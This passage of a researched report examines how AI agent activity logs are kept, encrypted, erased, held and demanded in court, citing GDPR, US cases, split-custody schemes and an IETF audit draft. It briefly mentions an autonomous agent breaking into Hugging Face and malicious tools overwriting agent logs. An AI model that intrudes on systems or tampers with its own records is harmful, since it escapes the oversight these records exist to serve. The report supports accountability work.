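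This also makes write-once storage easier to reconcile with privacy law. The encrypted records can go into storage that blocks deletion, while the keys stay in a system that allows deletion. The keys take little space. If 1,000 developers each generate 400 agent requests a day, one 32-byte key per request adds up to 12.8 MB a day.

The method has some traps:

- Destroying a key achieves nothing if a backup still has it, or if someone has already exported the readable text.
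- Times, names and file paths outside the encrypted part survive, so personal details belong inside it.
- An ordinary hash of the readable text also survives and lets an attacker test guesses. The chain should cover only the encrypted version.
- Since requests repeat the history, erasing one customer's number may mean destroying dozens of keys. If the recorder stores each message once, it can give each message its own key and destroy just one.

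The company should log who destroyed each key, when and why. Otherwise, an auditor can't tell a lawful erasure from an attempt to hide an incident.

### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any record with information about identifiable people. Pseudonymisation, as defined in Article 4, hides a person's identity but lets someone with additional information restore it. Pseudonymised data is still personal data for a company that has that information, so the GDPR normally still covers a log of hashed customer numbers. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice accepted that such data may not be personal for a recipient with no realistic way to identify anyone. An auditor who receives only the latest hash of an encrypted log is probably in that position.

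Article 6 of the GDPR requires one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Employees' consent is a weak ground, because people who depend on their employer can't easily refuse. A company will more often rely on its legitimate interests, which means weighing its need for the record against the interests of the people in it. If the AI Act requires the company to keep logs, that obligation can be the ground. Health data and other sensitive categories need a further justification under Article 9.

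Under Article 5 of the GDPR, the company must state its purpose, collect only the data needed for it (minimisation) and delete the data when the purpose ends. The company therefore can't freely use a record made for investigating incidents to rank employees. It must also tell people that it is processing their data, but Article 14 allows an exception for strangers whose emails an agent happened to read, if informing each of them would take disproportionate effort.

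Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but exempts data that the company needs to meet a legal duty or to bring or defend legal claims. An actual dispute fits the second exception much better than a general fear of being sued. The GDPR does not define erasure, so a company that erases data by destroying the encryption keys should record why nobody can recover it. Encryption can also spare the company from having to notify every person affected by a theft under Article 34, if the thieves cannot read what they took.

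Employers face further limits. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), an employer had fired an engineer after reading messages from his work chat account, some of them to his fiancée and brother. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that the Romanian courts had not protected his privacy, partly because they had not checked whether the employer had told him in advance how far the monitoring would go or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. In Germany, works councils, where they exist, have a say over technical systems that can monitor staff, and a gateway that logs every prompt very likely counts as such a system.

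### Interception and consent in the United States

US federal law makes it a crime to intercept electronic communications, but 18 U.S.C. § 2511 has an exception for anyone who takes part in the communication or has one participant's consent. The exception does not apply if the purpose is to commit a crime or a civil wrong. A gateway should usually qualify for the exception, since the company's own software sends the requests and employees can consent through a written policy. A decrypting proxy carries more risk, because it could capture an employee's private conversations if the list of addresses it decrypts is drawn up carelessly.

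Some states are stricter. California's Penal Code requires everyone in a confidential communication to consent before anyone records it, so a company whose agent talks to customers by phone or chat should announce the recording at the start. New York and Connecticut require employers to give staff written notice of electronic monitoring.

### When a court wants the record

Chat records increasingly turn up in court. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that calls chatbots "custodians of a fast-growing trove of intimate data". Investigators can also get conversations from the customer's own copy. In November 2025, FBI agents searched the home of Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with fraud, and seized about 31 documents that recorded his exchanges with Claude about his defence.

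Heppner argued that attorney-client privilege protected them. Rakoff (2026), in *United States of America v. Bradley Heppner*, rejected this for three reasons:

- Claude is not a lawyer.
- The exchanges were not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on them and disclose them to third parties.
- Heppner had not used Claude to obtain legal advice from it, a point the judge thought closer than the other two.

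Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The documents were also not work product, a separate protection for material prepared for a lawsuit, because Heppner had acted without his lawyers' direction. The judge wrote that if the lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have counted as their agent.

Other courts have protected AI conversations. A Texas court protected a ChatGPT consultation in a commercial dispute, according to Gil (2026) in *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* ("You consulted AI before you went to a lawyer. Will you have to disclose the conversation?"). AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* lists another such ruling, *Warner v. Gilbarco*, and suggests that courts may treat business services with confidentiality terms differently from the public version of Claude that Heppner used.

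Until the law is settled, a company should store sessions that its lawyers direct separately from the general gateway log. Otherwise it may have to check thousands of ordinary coding sessions for legal advice before it can hand over any of them.

A missing record can cause trouble too. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a ruling about an expert witness. Her team had used AI prompts to choose the documents she reviewed, but nobody had kept a complete record of the prompts. The judge held that these prompts were part of the basis for her opinions, and US court rules require experts to disclose that basis.

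### The preservation order against OpenAI

A court can also stop a provider from deleting data, even when the customers who sent it are not involved in the lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles, and other news organisations joined. They wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence that it reproduced their work.

In January 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve everything and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. On 13 May, having received no commitment from OpenAI to preserve those chats, she ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even where a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, Wang, 2025).

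Lightcap (2025), in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands*, sets out whom the order affected, by OpenAI's account:

| Affected | Not affected |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu |
| API customers without zero data retention | API customers with zero data retention |

A company that ran agents through the ordinary API could therefore no longer count on OpenAI to delete its data after the usual 30 days. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein refused in June to reconsider the order.

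OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still required OpenAI to keep what it had already set aside, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to a list of website domains.

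The parties then disputed who could read the logs. Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI (2025) objected that more than 99.99% of them were irrelevant to the case. Stein upheld the order in January 2026. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that in doing so he rejected OpenAI's offer to search for the relevant conversations itself. Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI must produce millions of user conversation logs in discovery* explains that Stein relied on three safeguards: the smaller sample, the removal of identifying details, and a court order limiting who could see the data. Stein also considered the privacy interest weaker than in wiretapped phone calls, because users had voluntarily given their words to OpenAI.

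OpenAI removed the details with an AI tool that made over 19 billion redactions, according to a motion by the news organisations, News Plaintiffs (2026). Wang noted at a hearing that this meant more than a thousand redactions per log across some 15.4 million logs, and called the data unusable. OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports.

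The news organisations also allege that OpenAI destroyed nearly all its API logs after the lawsuit began and continued to delete chats after the May order. They say it therefore had to replace more than a million of the 20 million selected conversations. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that the outlets asked the court in July to punish the company and make it pay legal fees. OpenAI accused them of trying to "rewrite history" (MLex, *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'*, 2026). No ruling on the request appears to have been published.

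A company with its own gateway log can face the same demand. Once it expects a lawsuit, it must stop deleting relevant records or destroying their encryption keys. It should be able to suspend deletion for particular accounts or sessions, because a system that can only suspend all deletion would preserve far more private data than the case requires.

### Recording less, or keeping it for less time

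The simplest protection is not to make the record. Nobody can steal or subpoena text that a company never stored, and employees can work without wondering who will read their prompts. The OpenAI case supports this, since OpenAI had nothing to preserve for API customers with zero data retention. Most sessions also never lead to an investigation, so a full record exposes many people to help investigate a few incidents.

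A short retention period partly addresses this objection. If the company deletes content after 30 days, a thief who copies the log once gets about 8% of what a year's archive would hold. But a thief who stays in the system can copy each day's records as they arrive. A court order can also suspend the deletion, and employees still know that someone may read what they write before it is deleted.

Short retention also weakens investigations that start late. Keeping some types of data longer than others can reduce this problem. For an ordinary coding agent, a company might keep encrypted content for 90 days and metadata for a year, and keep records of sessions involved in an incident until the case closes. If an agent has access to medical files, the company might need to delete content sooner. For a high-risk system under the AI Act, it will need to keep the required logs for at least six months.

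## Deciding who holds the record

Retention and deletion rules protect people only if whoever holds the record follows them. The holder can also lose the record, leak it or refuse to hand it over. In July 2026, an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan, who wrote *halo-record*, points out that, according to Hugging Face, investigators could retrieve only some of the agent's logs.

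### Seven possible holders

The entries below are judgements about incentives, and a contract or a law can change them.

| Holder | Motive to alter or hide the record | What it could leave out | Access after an incident | Harm from a theft | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | Strong if the user's own instruction caused the damage | Any session, by turning off the recorder | Immediate for the user, uncertain for others | One person's work | Very low |
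| Employer | Strong once outsiders seek damages | Traffic that its gateway misses or that it deletes | Minutes for its staff, perhaps months for outsiders | The company's code, secrets and staff messages | A gateway, storage and people to run them |
| Agent software's vendor | Strong if its program failed | Anything its program does not report | Depends on the contract | Many customers' data | Usually part of the price |
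| Provider | Strong if its model or its billing is in doubt | Any entry in its own log | Minutes for what customers can export; otherwise perhaps a court order | Very many customers' data | Low, since it already keeps logs |
| Independent escrow body | Weak, unless it depends on one side's fees | Whatever the other parties never send it | Days, under agreed conditions | Many customers' data, or almost nothing if it holds only hashes | A new fee |
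| Insurer | Strong when the record decides a claim | Whatever the customer never sends it | Fast during a claim | Many policyholders' data | Partly covered by the premium |
| Public investigator | Usually weak | Incidents that it does not take on | Fast for a few serious incidents | Sensitive files from those cases | Public money |

Users have a good claim to a record of their own words, and a copy protects them if their employer blames them for something an agent did. But according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep that copy in a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

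An employer can act on the record within minutes and knows what it allowed the agent to do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* gives organisations that deploy agents the job of protecting the logs. However, the employer is also the party an injured customer would probably sue. Its record may also be incomplete, since *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) notes that deployers may be unable to monitor some of the context that users give a model.

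The vendor of the agent software can record approvals and other decisions that never reach the network. But in Kuan's view, a vendor that hands over its own logs and asks for trust breaks the oldest rule of auditing. Kuan says vendors accept outside checks because these checks help them close sales.

Only the provider has the model's raw reasoning. The customer cannot edit the provider's log, which helps when the customer is under suspicion but not when the provider is. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) models an internal audit that relies on the provider's logs and uses the same family of models as the agent it checks. In the worst case, the audit finds nothing. This result follows from how the paper's model treats weak evidence, not from a test of real audits, but it is a good reason to want a second source.

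An escrow body, which keeps material for other parties under agreed rules, has no stake in who caused the damage, but it may hesitate to upset the customer that pays it. US lawmakers have the same worry about AI auditors. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a Canary Institute analysis, a 2026 bill would have a federal watchdog report each year on whether those auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

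Insurers can require good records before they sell a policy, and Kuan reports that some have begun to ask about tamper-evident logs. But after a loss, an insurer could search the same records for grounds to deny the claim, which gives its customers a reason to record less.

A public investigator with legal powers could demand evidence from every side. That is a strong argument for giving the investigator access after an incident, but a weak one for letting the investigator hold the records before one, because a government store of everyone's prompts would be a tool for surveillance.

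For most companies, the employer is the best holder of the readable content, because it needs that content for daily oversight. But someone else should be able to show whether the employer has changed it.

### Split custody

Split custody divides the evidence so that no party can both read it and rewrite it unnoticed.

1. The customer, the provider and an outside party agree in advance on what events allow a release, who may read the material and how quickly each side must respond.
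2. The customer's gateway encrypts each exchange with its own key and adds the encrypted version to a hash chain. The customer keeps the content and the keys.
3. Every hour, the gateway sends the outside party the number of records and the latest hash. The outside party notes the time of arrival and alerts the others if a message is missing.
4. The provider keeps its own log, including the `request-id` of each request.
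5. When a dispute begins, either side sends a notice that lists the disputed requests, and both suspend deletion of them.
6. An examiner whom both sides accept receives the disputed records and their keys from the customer, the matching entries from the provider, and the hashes from the outside party.
7. The examiner reports the result and destroys the copies when the case closes.

The outside party holds only counts, times and hashes, so a theft would expose nothing else. These records take almost no space, so the arrangement mainly requires the examiner's time.

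Unlike hashes, the provider's log can reveal requests that the customer left out of its record. Zhao and colleagues explain that financial auditors check whether a company's books are complete by starting from outside sources, such as confirmations from third parties. The examiner can similarly start from the provider's entries and check them against the customer's record.

With some common encryption methods, a dishonest customer can prepare one encrypted file that two different keys decrypt into two different texts. The customer could then choose which text to reveal after a dispute began. Putting a hash of each key in the chain prevents this.

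The customer could also block an investigation by destroying its keys. To guard against this, it can protect them with a master key and split that key into three shares, any two of which recover it. The customer, an arbitrator and a law firm might hold one each. The method relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line. If the secret is 17 and the line rises by 5 at each step, the shares are 22, 27 and 32. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the step is 5 and work back to 17, but one share isn't enough because many lines pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic in which one share gives no information about the key. The encrypted files should also be in write-once storage, since the shares are useless without them.

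The release conditions should limit what each reader receives. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing auditors the policy versions, permissions and manual overrides, and showing a person affected by an agent's action only that action, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

A large provider may refuse to negotiate such an agreement with a small customer. The customer can still arrange the other parts alone and export whatever the provider makes available.

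### A disputed order

Suppose a hotel chain's AI purchasing agent orders chairs, and the supplier's invoice lists 4,000 instead of 400. The agent program's transcript contains a call to `place_order` with a quantity of 4,000, so the hotel chain blames the model. The model's provider replies that its log shows an order for 400.

| Holder | What the examiner receives | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
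| Hotel chain | The reply as it reached the gateway | `"quantity": 400.0` |
| Hotel chain | The reply as the gateway passed it on | `"quantity": 4000` |
| Provider | The completion | `"quantity": 400.0` |
| Provider | The agent's next request, sent four seconds later | A history that gives the quantity as 4,000 |
| Outside party | The count and hash from 12:00 | A match with the hotel chain's records |

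The gateway was translating replies between two providers' formats, and a fault in that step removed the decimal point. The hotel chain's own software therefore caused the order. The chain has a motive to hide the reply as it first arrived, but the original and translated replies are in the same record, which the noon hash covers. If the chain removes either version, the record fails the check.

The dispute is harder to settle if both of the gateway's versions contain 4,000 while the provider's log has 400. The agent's next request is then important evidence, because it repeats the history and the provider's own log has a copy. That request shows that the hotel chain's side had 4,000 within seconds, long before the invoice arrived, so the chain is unlikely to have invented it as an excuse.

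That still doesn't prove the provider sent 4,000. Someone between the provider and the gateway could have changed the reply, or the provider could have edited its log during the two days. If the provider also sent hourly hashes to the outside party, the examiner could detect most such edits. Only a signed response would show directly what the provider sent.

### The IETF draft on auditing agents

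*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, would spread the recording among more parties by having each participant record its own behaviour. The user's side would record instructions and approvals, the agent would record its actions and the tasks it hands to others, and outside services would record what they carried out. This description follows the September 2026 version. Mirja Kühlewind of Ericsson and Henk Birkholz of the research institute Fraunhofer SIT published the first version in May 2026.

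Each request carries a shared context, which could travel in web headers or access tokens. The context includes an identifier for the whole task, a reference to the previous event, and the names of whoever is acting and whoever they are acting for. An auditor can use these to join records from different companies.

In the draft's example, a user asks for a cheap flight. The user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. If the user's agent asked for the cheapest seat and the agency's agent asked the airline for business class, the linked records would indicate that the error arose at the agency.

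Participants can also register records with a third-party log that only accepts additions. The log's receipt shows that a record existed, while a separate statement about the software and machine that produced the record helps show that the record is authentic. Both are optional. Each agent can also send copies of its records to the agents it deals with, so that each side holds the other's evidence.

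The third-party log can hold hashes instead of conversations, but even a hash reveals that something happened at a certain time. The shared identifier may also let services follow a user from one to another. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service when the services don't need to match records. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the operators collude.

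The draft gives the model provider no separate role. To use the design in a dispute like the one over the chairs, the parties would have to treat the provider as one of the outside services and persuade it to keep matching records.

Companies cannot yet adopt the proposal as a finished standard because it leaves the record formats and headers to future work. It is an individual submission without IETF endorsement, and the current version expires on 11 March 2027. In May, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a session to form a working group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as co-proponents. The IETF declined the request on 6 July but returned to the subject at its November meeting.

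### Cars, aircraft and web certificates

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves measurements such as speed and braking around the time of a crash. Until 2015, the United States had no federal standard for who owned this data or who could use it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Report 114-147*. The *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* made the data the property of the car's owner or lessee. It became law that December as part of the *Fixing America's Surface Transportation Act*.

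Others may retrieve the data only in five situations:

- A court or another authority with jurisdiction authorises it.
- An owner or lessee consents.
- Federal safety investigators need it and do not disclose the owner's identity.
- Emergency medical services need it after a crash.
- Researchers use it to study traffic safety and do not disclose the owner's identity.

This rule on access to car crash data is a useful model for release conditions because it gives one party control and lists the exceptions in advance. However, the law firm Hirst Applegate notes that consent must come from "an owner", who need not have owned the car when it crashed. An insurer that takes over a wrecked car might therefore be able to consent. A custody agreement should specify whose consent counts if a company is sold or goes bankrupt.

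The comparison with a car's event data recorder fails because a gateway log can contain more data and describe more people. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) extends the recording from 5 seconds at two readings a second to 20 seconds at ten, which raises the total for each measurement from about 10 readings to about 200. Manufacturers have four years from September 2028 to phase in the change (Federal Register, 2026). A gateway log can hold months of text from employees, customers and strangers, so treating it as one owner's property would ignore most of the people in it. Owning the car's data also doesn't give the driver a right to the manufacturer's internal records, but an agent's customer may need the provider's log.

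Flight recorders are a better precedent for public investigators. US regulations require an airline to preserve the recorders after an accident until the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) takes custody or releases them. Federal law bars the NTSB from publishing the cockpit voice recording, but the board does publish a transcript of the relevant parts, so investigators can use private evidence without making all of it public. The law also keeps the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages.

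But plane crashes are rare and obvious, while an agent may leak data for months before anyone notices, and no agency could take custody of every company's logs. Regulators also require planes to carry sealed flight recorders, whereas a customer using an agent can usually configure or turn off its own recorder. *Congress moves at tech pace* explains that aviation also encourages people to admit mistakes, since those who promptly report a near miss usually avoid punishment. A company that hands over its agent's record has no similar protection.

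Public logs of web certificates show how outsiders can check records that they do not control. An authority that issues a certificate for a website submits it to logs run by other organisations, and major browsers reject certificates that lack proof of submission. The website's owner can search the logs for certificates that the owner did not request.

Outsiders can check logged certificates because certificates are public, but they can't tell from a hash of a private completion that a quantity is wrong. Browsers also make it hard to leave a certificate out of the log, whereas an agent's order isn't rejected when its record is missing. A supplier could create a similar incentive by accepting large orders from agents only if they come with a receipt from an independent log.

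### What authorities could demand

US lawmakers proposed several reporting duties in 2026. The FRONTIER Act, which may be the furthest developed, was introduced on 23 July and, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is still before a House committee. It would require developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations to report critical safety incidents to a new Commerce Department official within 72 hours. State attorneys general could opt in to receive the reports, and penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026).

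An incident report contains much less information than a record. *Congress moves at tech pace* finds that the bill requires a report to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Regulators could ask for more later, but the bill gives them no power to demand documents. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without independent verification and records made at the time.

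Other proposals are less settled or cover less:

| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Require AI companies to notify the Commerce Department of certain dangerous incidents within seven days of discovery |
| SAFE AI Act, an outline from November 2026 | Require leading AI developers to report incidents and publish more about their safety, with penalties and emergency powers |
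| A bipartisan bill from November 2026 | Create a review board for cybersecurity and AI |

PYMNTS reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act would also have the Commerce Department inform Congress of the most serious threats within 48 hours. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) outlines the SAFE AI bill, which its sponsors are still writing. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes the proposed board.

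To be useful, a review board needs legal powers and protection from being dissolved. The Cyber Safety Review Board, created in 2022 and modeled on the NTSB, had no basis in statute and could not compel evidence. The government dissolved it in January 2025 while it was investigating a breach of US telephone companies.

None of these proposals clearly gives authorities a right to obtain an ordinary customer's gateway log, or outside researchers a right to study one. For now, investigators who want such a log will mostly need the customer's consent or existing legal powers. A company can write both kinds of access into its custody agreement. The agreement could let researchers study records of closed incidents after an examiner removes personal details. It could also require the examiner to preserve relevant records as soon as a public investigator with authority over the case asks for them.
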